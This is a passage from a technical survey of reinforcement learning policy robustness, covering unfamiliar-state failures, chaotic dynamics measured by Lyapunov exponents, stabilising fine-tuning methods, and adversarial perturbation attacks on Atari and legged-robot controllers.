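
### From narrow experience to narrow competence

Lan and colleagues conclude that many policies memorise how to act in a limited set of states and do not learn to control the body in general. They argue that this happens because a reinforcement learning agent trains on episodes it produces itself. Early in training, its actions are fairly random and take it to many kinds of state, but as it settles on one way of moving, most of its new experience comes from moving that way.

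Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six trained humanoid policies visited and found little overlap, even between two policies trained with the same algorithm. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can exaggerate gaps, but the policies' different postures also suggest that they visited different states. Reinforcement learning is not the narrowest form of training, though. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that robot policies trained by trial and error covered more of the workspace than policies that copied recorded demonstrations.

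Training corrects a policy only in the states it visits during training. In other states, the network still produces an action, but that action has not been tested. The policy may fail there, but it will not necessarily do so, because a network can apply what it has learned to similar states.

Training can also make a policy worse in states off its usual route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the cause policy confounding. In one of their grid worlds, an agent must collect a key near the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. It can't see whether it is holding the key, so it has to remember. In training it always starts at the left, and once it has learned the best route, it always has the key by the time it reaches the third cell. From there it can choose the right action from its position alone, so the network can stop using its memory of the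 key without losing reward. If the agent then starts beside the door, it goes to the door without the key.

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on three small tasks of this kind, with ten seeds each. PPO's score from unfamiliar situations rose at first, then fell as its policy settled on one route, while its score on the original task stayed high. DQN scored well in both because it also learned from stored experience of its earlier, more varied behaviour. When they cut this stored experience from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN developed the same weakness as PPO. They did not test whether the effect matters in realistic tasks.

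In the follow-up *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that agents are less prone to such habits if they learn from the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average in that state. This gives common actions less influence on each update and rare actions more. PPO normally uses the advantage already, so its failures in the earlier experiments suggest that this protection is partial at best. Suau also found that the batch size and how the code rescales advantages can change what the agent learns to ignore.

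In drone racing, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) found that policies trained on one track had in effect memorised a single flight path. One policy crashed when the researchers added a gate along the path it already flew.

A policy may still be competent in states it has not visited. SAC humanoids passed most of their takeovers from other SAC policies, and ants passed at least 90% on average. Some failures may also be due more to the difficulty of the state than to its unfamiliarity. Lin and colleagues expect control policies to fail more often far from the stable state, whatever their training. A stranger's success shows that recovery from a state is possible, but it may still be hard. When Lan and colleagues took strangers from SAC runs with randomly chosen settings, the failure rate of ordinary SAC humanoids dropped from 38.0%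 to 16.6%. They suggest that these strangers moved more slowly, which made the takeover easier.

### Practising from more starting states

If narrow experience causes the failures, training from more varied states should reduce them. Lan and colleagues trained SAC policies that began about 90% of their episodes from states on other SAC policies' runs. With 16 of these other policies, the humanoid's failure rate when starting from states reached by an unfamiliar SAC policy fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. With only one, it rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent overfit to that policy's way of running.

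Training 16 extra policies takes a lot of compute, so their main remedy, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, uses states from the agent's own past. During training, it saves states that led to high reward over the following 50 steps. About nine in ten episodes then start from a saved state and last 100 steps. The method draws five saved states and picks the one with the lowest predicted return, on the theory that the agent is least familiar with it. SAC humanoids' predictions were lower for unfamiliar states. They averaged 590 for the agents' own usual states but, in takeovers from other SAC policies, 305 for the states the agents survived and 103 for those where they failed.

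| Humanoid test | Standard SAC | SAC with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular starts | 0.62% | 0.45% |
| After SAC | 38.0% | 5.77% |
| After TD3 | 33.6% | 3.76% |
| After PPO | 48.8% | 9.95% |
| After SA-PPO | 83.8% | 25.2% |

The remedied policies had about the same regular returns as before and used the same three million training steps. But the results depend on the settings. On the hopper, the best setting reduced failures after a SAC stranger from 32.6% to 9.8%, while other settings left them above 23%.

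Keeping more old data did not have the same effect. When SAC could store every training step, the humanoid's failure rate after a SAC stranger was 34.1%, hardly better than before, and the walker's rose from 26.9% to 41.3%. This differs from the DQN result in the grid worlds. Restarting an episode from a state produces data on where the current policy's actions lead, while an old record contains what an earlier policy did there.

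Other experiments also support training from varied starts. Witty and colleagues had their Amidar agent take 50 random actions at the start of each training episode, and its score from human starting points almost doubled. It also did better from states that normal play could never reach. *Explore-Go* (2024), which adds a phase of pure exploration to the start of each episode, had mixed results on Procgen, a set of computer-generated games. The paper suggests that the exploration may often have failed to reach interesting new states. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot manipulation policy trained from many different stages of the task succeeded from a much wider range of positions than one trained from starts based on demonstrations.

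### How often a policy meets unfamiliar states

A policy in use normally controls the body from start to finish, so it may rarely reach a state that another policy produced. If the PPO humanoid stays in its original simulator, its regular failure rate of 3.9% is therefore the relevant figure, and the relay test's 81.6% would be a very poor forecast. The relay test also doesn't show how likely a policy is to meet each state, since Lan and colleagues chose the other policies.

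The objection is weaker when something else can move the body or take control. Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human mid-journey. Some robots also have a separate recovery policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains agents alongside a second agent that can intervene, and also tests the finished policy with that second agent switched off. After a fall, a recovery policy may return control to the walking policy in a state unfamiliar to it. *UniReLo* (2026) warns that a humanoid can appear to have recovered but be unable to keep walking, and fall again. It therefore trains a single policy for both getting up and walking.

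Even a small change to the scene can put a policy in a situation its training did not cover. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested two vision-language-action models on tasks where the target object had almost always been in the same place. It moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and checked that a reference could still solve the task. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% from the standard starts to 22.1%, while π0.5's fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%.

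Training from unfamiliar states may also reduce failures from ordinary ones. Lan and colleagues' hoppers failed in 5.75% of regular episodes when trained with standard SAC and in 0.42% when trained with this remedy. The failure rate under standard SAC varied widely between policies, so a few bad policies may account for much of the difference.

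## Chaotic behaviour after tiny changes of state

The relay tests put a body into postures that were rare in the policy's training, but a far smaller change can also alter an episode. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) ran a SAC policy on the Control Suite's walking task from starting states that differed only in the torso's angle, changed by 0.0005° in either direction. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly separated, and they earned noticeably different total rewards. Neither the policy nor the simulator had any randomness, so the closed loop between them must have amplified the difference.

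### Lyapunov exponents

Let d₀ be the distance between two almost identical starting states, and dₜ the distance between the two trajectories after t steps. If the distance changes by about the same factor at every step, then dₜ ≈ d₀e^(λt), and the rate λ is a Lyapunov exponent. The rate depends on the direction of the initial gap. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the rate in the direction that grows fastest,

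λ₁ = lim (1/t) ln(dₜ/d₀),

where d₀ goes to zero first and t then goes to infinity. The order matters because a body can only move so far, and a gap of ordinary size would soon stop growing.

With a largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, of 0.05 per step, a small gap between two trajectories grows by about 5% at each step. Growing from 0.0001 to order one takes ln(10,000)/0.05, or about 184 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only 138 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the Lyapunov time, 1/λ₁, as a rough limit on prediction. Here it is 20 steps, during which an error grows 2.7-fold, so a forecast from very accurate measurements can last for several Lyapunov times.

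A system whose state has N dimensions has N exponents. A tiny ball of starting states stretches into an ellipsoid as the system runs, and each exponent gives the growth rate of one axis. The sum of the exponents gives the growth rate of the ellipsoid's volume. Young and Pugeault use the two signs to sort systems into three classes:

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Class | Neighbouring trajectories |
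|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate exponentially, but stay within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate exponentially |

A positive maximal Lyapunov exponent alone does not prove chaos. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that an unstable equilibrium is enough to produce one. In one of their examples, the state is a number between −1 and 1, and the policy multiplies it by a constant θ greater than 1 at every step until it reaches the end of the range. A state of exactly 0 stays at 0, while a state of 0.0001 climbs to 1 and stays there. The exponent at 0 is ln θ, which is positive, but the motion is simple and predictable.

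### Estimating the exponents

Young and Pugeault estimated all N exponents with a procedure that Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980:

1. Draw a starting state from the task's usual distribution. For each dimension of the state, make a copy and shift it by 0.0001 in that dimension only.
2. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps under the same policy. The difference between each copy and the original is a gap vector.
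3. Make the gap vectors perpendicular to one another. The first keeps its direction, and each later vector loses whatever part of it points along the earlier ones. Record the logarithm of each remaining length divided by 0.0001.
4. Rescale every gap vector to a length of 0.0001, move the copies accordingly, and return to step 2.
5. After 1,000 steps, add up the 100 logarithms for each vector and divide by 1,000. The results are the exponents.

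Rescaling keeps the gaps small enough to go on growing or shrinking exponentially. If the vectors did not stay perpendicular, they would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction, and their growth rates would all give λ₁.

Young and Pugeault averaged the results over 20 starting states, which was enough for the estimates to settle. Because the runs are of limited length, a gap that grows briefly and then stops growing can still raise the estimates slightly. Proving that a system is stable takes other tools, such as Lyapunov functions.

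### Exponents of trained policies

The experiment covered SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven Control Suite tasks, with three training seeds per algorithm and task. Pointmass, Cartpole Balance and Cartpole Swingup have four-dimensional states. In Pointmass, the policy moves a point to a target. The other four tasks have 18-dimensional states. The policy controls a two-legged body in Walker Stand, Walker Walk and Walker Run, and a running body in Cheetah Run. Every algorithm scored much better than a controller that took no actions.

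On the three simple tasks, policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative maximal Lyapunov exponents, so the effect of a small change of state died away. These tasks reward the policy for holding the system in one place, which encourages trajectories to converge. On the walker and cheetah tasks, policies from all three algorithms had a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents, which indicates chaos.

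Dreamer was the exception to this split, because its policies were mildly chaotic even on the simple tasks. Their average exponents were 0.033 on Pointmass, 0.025 on Cartpole Balance and 0.015 on Cartpole Swingup. The system kept circling within a high-reward region instead of settling at one point. Dreamer's exponent on Cheetah Run was 0.034, hardly more than on Pointmass, while its exponents on the walker tasks ranged from 0.13 to 0.17.

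When no actions were applied, the maximal exponent was zero on every task, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the policies themselves make the systems sensitive. This baseline is a weak comparison for the walker, because an idle walker collapses. The zero exponent shows that a passive body is not chaotic, but it does not show whether any policy could make the same body walk without chaos.

Young and Pugeault also treated the sequence of rewards as a trajectory with a single exponent. On the simple tasks, this exponent was negative for all three algorithms, including Dreamer. Two cart-poles controlled by Dreamer could therefore follow different paths while their rewards converged. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward exponent was positive.

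The reward exponent can be positive even when an episode's total reward changes little. For example, two walkers half a stride apart may earn different rewards at any moment but finish with the same total. Young and Pugeault tested the effect on total reward by shifting the starting state of a SAC walker by varying amounts in one fixed direction. The total reward jumped up and down as the shift grew, and the worst runs earned far less than the best, even though the policy performed well on average.

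### How rough the training objective can become

Diverging trajectories can also make the objective hard to optimise. A function is Lipschitz continuous at a point if changing its input by a small amount δ changes its value by at most a constant times δ. Hölder continuity with exponent α replaces δ with δ^α. When α is below 1, this permits much larger changes in value, and the function may have no slope.

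Wang and colleagues proved that if λ₁ is greater than −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor, the objective is Hölder continuous in the policy's weights with exponent

α = −ln γ / λ₁.

The same holds for the return as a function of the starting state. At the common discount factor of 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01 per step, and all seven of Dreamer's average exponents were above it.

The formula compares how fast trajectories diverge with how fast rewards are discounted. A gap of δ reaches order one after about ln(1/δ)/λ₁ steps, after which the two trajectories' rewards may be unrelated. If λ₁ is 0.05 and δ is 0.0001, this takes 184 steps. By then discounting has reduced the weight of all later rewards to 0.99¹⁸⁴, or 16% of the total, so the gap can change the objective by up to about 16%. Because α is only 0.2 here, halving that share would require a gap about 31 times smaller. Below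 the threshold, discounting outpaces divergence and the return is Lipschitz continuous in the starting state.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The policy is deterministic, and its actions are Lipschitz continuous in both the state and the weights.
- The physics and the cost (the quantity to minimise, in place of a reward to maximise) are also Lipschitz continuous, and the cost is never negative.
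- The state stays within a bounded set.
- The episode never ends, and the objective discounts later costs.
- The gap between neighbouring trajectories never exceeds a constant times δe^(λ₁t).

Wang and colleagues note that the objective is smooth if episodes have a fixed length and the physics is differentiable. Ending an episode when the agent falls violates these conditions, because the return can then jump. Even a smooth objective can be so steep that its slope is of little use for training.

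The theorem limits how rough the objective can be, but does not guarantee that it is rough. If every state costs the same, the objective is flat however chaotic the system is. Wang and colleagues' example of a rough objective uses their system that multiplies the state by θ, with the distance from 0 as the cost. The change in return in this example reaches the theorem's limit, so no tighter limit is possible under the same conditions.

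They also tested neural network policies by moving the weights in tiny steps along an estimated gradient. For a single pendulum, which is not chaotic, the objective was nearly a straight line. For Acrobot, they estimated α at 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9. The hopper's objective was almost straight at a discount factor of 0.8, uneven at 0.9 and extremely jagged at 0.99. These networks had random weights, so the plots show what the objective may look like early in training. The return landscapes that Rahn and colleagues measured are better evidence about trained policies.

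Training can still succeed because exploration adds random noise to the actions, which smooths the objective. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) showed that this smoothing works in the same way that heat flow evens out temperatures. Too little noise leaves the objective jagged and too much smooths away the best policy, and training on a hopper standing task failed in both cases. Switching off the noise after training also removes the smoothing. In 2025, *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* linked flatter objectives to policies that are more robust to altered actions.

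### Chaos without falls

Young and Pugeault argue that a chaotic policy is not a robust controller. This is true if robustness means following nearly the same trajectory after a disturbance. However, a chaotic policy will not necessarily fall or earn less reward, because its trajectories can separate and all still succeed, as in cart-pole.

Chaotic policies can still score highly. Dreamer's maximal exponent was larger on Walker Stand, at 0.169, than on any of the other six tasks, yet its policies averaged 973 out of 1,000 there. The test episodes began from randomly drawn states, so chaos evidently led to good trajectories most of the time. However, a high average can include rare failures, and the experiment did not count falls. Some tiny changes of state reduced the SAC walker's total reward considerably.

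Research on human walking treats sensitivity to tiny disturbances and the ability to survive large ones as separate properties. Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues compared the two in *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures* (2021), using simulated passive walkers, which are pairs of rigid legs that walk down a slope without a motor. They tried 2,800 combinations of slope and mass for walkers with pointed feet, and 728 combinations of slope and foot radius for walkers with round feet. For each stable gait, they found the largest step up and step down in the floor that the walker could survive. They also estimated a short-term version of the maximal exponent under tiny variations in floor height.

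For the round-footed walkers, this exponent poorly predicted how large a step they could survive. The only measure that predicted robustness reasonably well for both kinds of walker was how much the foot's impact with the ground enlarges or shrinks small disturbances. Its rank correlation with robustness in the round-footed walkers was −0.80 for steps in the floor and −0.69 for pushes and pulls. Jin and colleagues note that the exponent correlated well with robustness in an earlier study of a different walker, so the relationship depends on the model. Their walkers had regular gaits and no learned controller, which limits what the result implies about chaotic neural network policies.

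Walking can in principle become chaotic, as in the model of *Ankle Push-Off Based Mathematical Model for Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease*, where changing the timing of the calf muscles turns a regular gait into a chaotic one. The chaotic range lies between regular walking and freezing, so the walker keeps moving but may be close to failure. However, irregular steps do not prove that a gait is chaotic. Ahn and Hogan (2013), in *Long-Range Correlations in Stride Intervals May Emerge from Non-Chaotic Walking Dynamics*, reproduced the irregular timing of healthy human strides with a model that cannot be chaotic.

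### High returns with unstable control

A policy can also earn a high return even if its control is unstable in a few cases. The mathematician Rudolf Kalman warned in 1960 that engineers often wrongly assumed optimal control to be stable, according to *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2022). Song and colleagues argue that the same mistake is easy to make when reinforcement learning trains one policy for many versions of a task.

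Their explanation is that the limit of stability differs between versions, while training maximises the average return over all of them. Suppose that x changes at the rate −x + u in one version and −x + 20u in another, where u is the action. Under the policy u = 0.5x, the rate is −0.5x in the first version, so x shrinks to zero, but 9x in the second, so x grows rapidly. Such a policy can still have a higher average return than one that is stable in every version, if it does slightly better in the common versions and the second version is rare enough.

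Song and colleagues trained PPO to press a simulated peg against a surface at a given place and with a given force. The surface's shape and stiffness varied at random. Training episodes lasted 8 seconds, about four times as long as the peg needed to reach its goal, and the reward penalised abrupt changes in action. The researchers ran 8,000 test episodes of 16 seconds at regular points during training.

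Returns looked steady, but in some episodes the peg oscillated or drifted away from its goal. The share of episodes with a final error above 0.2 rose from 0.06% after 5,000 training episodes to 0.85% after 9,000. The share with an error above 0.4 stayed below 0.5%. Drift can go unnoticed in training because a policy may hold the peg near its goal for 8 seconds and let it drift away later. When the researchers used a model of the physics to constrain the policy to be stable, no test episode had an error above 0.4. Returns also improved slightly, from about −100 to −70.

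A simple feedback rule could solve this task without oscillation or drift, so the problem lay in the learned policy. Song and colleagues do not determine how often learned policies oscillate or drift in other applications. Their measure of instability differs from the maximal Lyapunov exponent, because a peg that drifts steadily to the wrong place may still move predictably.

### Rewarding regular movement

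In *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning*, Gillen and Byl (2020) divided the return by the dimension of a body's motion for simpler policies without neural networks. Gillen and colleagues later did the same to make downloaded walkers more regular. Gillen and Byl took ten trained policies per task and continued training them on the divided return. They first trained the walkers normally. Normal training did not reliably produce ten good hoppers, so they first trained the hoppers on a return divided by a different estimate of dimension.

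Unlike the later work on Lyapunov exponents, their tests counted failures directly. They chose disturbances strong enough to make the ordinary policies fail about 20% of the time:

| Disturbance | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, more regular | Walker, ordinary | Walker, more regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in actions | 19% | 10% | 28% | 3% |
| Noise in observations | 20% | 25% | 18% | 10% |
| Random pushes | 17% | 10% | 20% | 0% |

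The hopper failed slightly more often with noisy observations, but every other failure rate in the table fell. Mean returns were also lower. The hoppers averaged 2,941, compared with 3,461 for those trained only on the other estimate, and the walkers averaged 3,034, compared with 3,758 for normally trained ones. Three of the ten walkers stopped walking and stood still, which makes the walkers' low failure rates less impressive.

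### Penalising divergence in Dreamer

To reduce chaotic behaviour, Young and Pugeault (2024) propose maximal Lyapunov exponent regularisation, which uses the environment model that Dreamer learns. This model is stochastic, so it can predict several different futures from the same state. At each training update, the method generates three 15-step futures and measures the variance between them, in both the predicted states and the model's internal representation. It adds this variance to the loss, which pushes the policy towards actions whose consequences vary less.

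| Task | Maximal exponent, without → with penalty | Return, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 870 → 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 979 → 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 781 → 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 973 → 962 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 949 → 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 646 → 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 738 → 675 |

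The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but only Pointmass became stable. On Walker Walk, a gap of 0.0001 would take about 66 steps to reach order one instead of 57, a small gain in predictability. The return fell most on Cheetah Run, by 8%. With three training seeds per task, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation on all the tasks except Pointmass. The penalised policies scored higher than ordinary Dreamer on four tasks and about the same on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The size of these gains did not follow the changes in the exponent. Walker Stand had the largest reduction in the exponent but no clear gain in score under noise, while the penalised policy for Cartpole Swingup scored higher under noise even though its exponent had risen. The penalty may therefore help for reasons that the maximal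 exponent does not capture.

### GIFT

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, published a method in April 2026 that can repair policies from other algorithms. Its starting point is that the usual rewards leave much of the body unconstrained. The humanoid's walking reward, for example, depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so small differences elsewhere can grow without any direct penalty. GIFT, short for Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning, adds a second phase of training:

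1. Run the trained policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states, and keep the sequence of observations from the run with the highest return. This is the reference trajectory.
2. At each step of the new training, find the point on the reference trajectory closest to the current observation. The target is the point that comes immediately after it.
3. Reward the policy for getting close to the target, using 1/((κd)² + 1), where d is the distance between the next observation and the target, and κ sets how fast the reward falls with distance.
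4. Continue training with the original algorithm on this reward alone, ignoring the task's own reward.

The policy therefore learns to return to one successful way of moving and to keep pace with it. Young and Pugeault trained SAC and PPO with three seeds each and tested them from 100 starting states. Each cell below gives the values before and after GIFT.

| Task | SAC return | SAC exponent | PPO return | PPO exponent |
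|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 976 → 974 | 0.0661 → 0.0047 | 961 → 904 | 0.0455 → 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 759 → 735 | 0.0841 → 0.0106 | 656 → 635 | 0.1068 → 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937 → 962 | 0.0654 → 0.0057 | 84 → 13 | 0.0116 → 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 920 → 940 | 0.1918 → 0.0034 | 28 → 4 | 0.0117 → 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 282 → 346 | 0.2058 → 0.0040 | 12 → 8 | 0.0096 → 0.0064 |

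On Walker Stand, the exponent fell from 0.0433 to 0.0036 for SAC and from 0.0084 to 0.0065 for PPO.

With SAC, the exponents fell by a factor of between 8 and 56, while returns fell by at most 3% (on Walker Run). The humanoid returns rose by 9% on average, but most of this increase came from Humanoid Run, where the results after GIFT varied widely between seeds. These policies are better evidence than the no-action baseline that how chaotic walking is depends on the policy and not just the body, because the same simulated humanoid can walk equally well with a much smaller exponent.

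The remaining exponents are positive, but they have far less effect within an episode. Before GIFT, a gap of 0.0001 on Humanoid Walk would have reached order one in about 48 steps. After GIFT, it would grow only about 30-fold in 1,000 steps, to 0.003. Even a perfectly regular gait has a maximal exponent of zero, because a body that is slightly ahead in its stride stays ahead. Some of these small positive values may therefore be measurement error around zero.

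PPO benefited much less from GIFT. Young and Pugeault describe the reduction for both algorithms as roughly tenfold, but PPO's exponents fell at most about threefold, and on Walker Walk the exponent rose while the return dropped by 6%. PPO had never learned the humanoid tasks, so GIFT had no good trajectory to use as a reference. PPO's exponents on those tasks were low even before GIFT, which shows that a body can be fairly insensitive to small changes and still fail at its task.

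Young and Pugeault attribute SAC's lower humanoid returns to falls. They show a run in which the original policy fell and the repaired one, starting from the same position, stayed upright, but they do not report how often either policy fell. They warn that the method may work poorly if an episode begins far from the states used to find the reference trajectory, or if the observations leave out important parts of the state. They tested divergence with changes of 0.0001, so their results do not show whether a repaired humanoid could recover from a hard push or take over from another policy.

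## Worst-case disturbances chosen by an adversary

Most small, random changes do a trained policy little harm, even when its closed loop is chaotic, but an adversary searches for the harmful ones. An adversarial perturbation is a change within a stated size limit, chosen, usually with the help of a program, to make a policy fail or lose reward.

The adversary may falsify the policy's observations, alter its actions before they reach the motors, push the body, issue bad commands or, in a game, control the opponent. The attack also depends on what the adversary knows about the policy. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only run the policy, or must develop the attack on a different one.

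Changes to observations are usually limited by a norm. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the adversary change every number in the observation by up to ε. An ℓ₁ limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, so the adversary can make a few large changes and leave the other numbers unchanged.

### Chosen and random errors of the same size

Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of its d inputs, with weights of equal size w but different signs. An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of ε would raise the inputs with positive weights by ε and lower the others by ε. Every change would push the output the same way, for a total shift of εdw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically shift the output by only about εw√d. Many Atari policies take four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so the chosen change would have about 168 times the effect of a random one. Real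 networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough for this reasoning to work.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) compared random noise with adversarial changes on six Atari games, using policies trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Random noise caused performance losses of 3% to 8%, where 100% is the loss from always taking the worst action. Adversarial changes of the same size, recalculated for every image, caused losses of 65% to 100% in five games and 10% in the sixth, James Bond. Korkmaz deliberately chose a size at which random noise has little effect, so the gap could be smaller at other sizes.

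Altering a policy's actions produces a similar gap between random and chosen disturbances. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) tested policies trained on recorded data for three MuJoCo bodies. To imitate faulty motors, they made each joint's torque up to 30% too strong or too weak for a whole episode. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the hopper scored 111.1 without errors, 62.9 with random errors and 13.7 with errors chosen by a search algorithm. With a limit of 50%, the ant's score fell from 119.9 to 86.6 with random errors and to −21.0 with chosen ones. Part of the gap may come from the size of the errors, because the random ones averaged half the limit while the search could use all of it.

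### The gradient-sign attack

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, brought these attacks from image classification to reinforcement learning. They used the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear near the current input x and adds the perturbation

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the policy's probabilities for the available actions, and J is a loss that is small when the policy strongly favours one action. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how each pixel affects that loss. The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, depending on the gradient's sign, which makes the policy's preferred action less likely. DQN has no action probabilities, so Huang and colleagues converted its return estimates into probabilities to calculate the attack.

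"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested policies trained to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, TRPO and A3C, the algorithm from which A2C derives. Small perturbations greatly reduced the score in every game and with every algorithm, and DQN's policies were generally the most vulnerable. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.001) often cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image can't store such a small change, because its brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the program had read the image.

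With an ℓ₁ limit, the attack changed a few pixels by large amounts and did even more damage for the same ε. In one Pong example, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. Attackers without the policy's weights could train their own policy for the same game and calculate the perturbation on that. This worked less well, but in most games the target policy still lost much of its score, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) independently reported the same kind of weakness in A3C policies for Pong.

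### Planning over a whole episode

The gradient-sign attack calculates a perturbation for each image separately. It lowers the probability of the policy's top-ranked action whether or not the replacement is worse, so changing more actions does not necessarily reduce reward more. In the game James Bond, Korkmaz calculated a perturbation from one randomly chosen image and added it to every image of another episode. This reduced the policy's performance by 61% on the same scale, compared with 10% for perturbations fitted to each image.

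An adversary that plans ahead can accept a harmless-looking step now because it makes a later one more damaging. If the policy under attack is frozen, finding such a plan is itself a reinforcement learning task. Writing aᵥ for the frozen policy's action and a for the adversary's, the adversary faces the transition function

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, aᵥ).

Because the policy is frozen, an adversary can treat it as part of the environment and train against it with a standard algorithm such as PPO. In the simplest version, the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward.

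*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes two ways to build such an adversary for observations. SA-RL learns to output the false observation directly. PA-AD learns which bad action to induce in the policy, then uses the gradient to find a false observation that produces it. PA-AD is easier to learn when the observation contains many more numbers than the action.

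### Making a walking robot fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained planning adversaries against two neural network controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first was a simple "blind" policy whose only inputs are commands and measurements of the robot's own body. The second also senses the terrain, and team CERBERUS used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments.

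The adversary is a second neural network, which receives the same observations as the controller. PPO trains it to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ(−aliveₜ + hₜ)] − λ ∏ᵢ ‖θᵢ‖∞.

The term aliveₜ equals 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary does best by causing a failure quickly. The bonus hₜ rewards the adversary for tilting or shaking the robot or overloading its joints, so it can learn before the robot first falls. The last term is a penalty, with strength λ, on the product of the sizes of the weights θᵢ in each layer of the adversary's network. This product limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. Without the penalty, the adversary switched abruptly between the largest positive and negative disturbances, which real sensor errors do not do.

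An adversary trained on the reverse of the robot's reward made the robot follow commands badly and strain its joints, but didn't make it fall. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots against an adversary, also gives the adversary its own reward for safety failures. It argues that when the two rewards are exact opposites, training can produce a weak adversary and a robot that is robust only to that adversary.

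For the blind policy, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis while it walked on flat ground. Shi and colleagues compared this adversary with four standard tests within the same limits: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and a brief random impact. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. The random tests may have missed the failure because the harmful sequence of pushes is extremely rare among random ones.

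People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds in their respective attacks. An adversary restricted to similar information and slower reactions needed 1.38 seconds.

For the competition controller, they chose limits based on experience with real robots:

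| What the adversary changed | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Commanded forward and sideways speed | 0.5 m/s in either direction |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 radians per second in either direction |
| Robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw | 3° in either direction |
| Force on each foot | 15 newtons in either direction |

The adversary could change each value by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step. The 3° limit was realistic, since motion capture showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. Changing the commands, the orientation estimate or the forces alone did not topple the robot, but changing any two together did. On simulated stairs, the adversary first turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then made it fall.

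To check the result on a real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues used only false orientation readings and bad commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and they stopped the test before it hit the floor. When they scaled the same errors down to 2°, it stayed up both in simulation and on the real robot. An adversary trained for the 2° limit might find a better attack, so this does not prove that the robot is safe at 2°.

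This controller had rarely failed in the field. Real sensor errors can reach 3°, but they seldom follow a sequence designed to topple the robot while a user gives bad commands. The attack shows that such falls are possible within realistic limits, but not how often they will happen. In simulation, the method also toppled a robot whose controller used a physics model to plan its movements, so the weakness is not unique to neural networks.

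### Attack, repair and renewed attack

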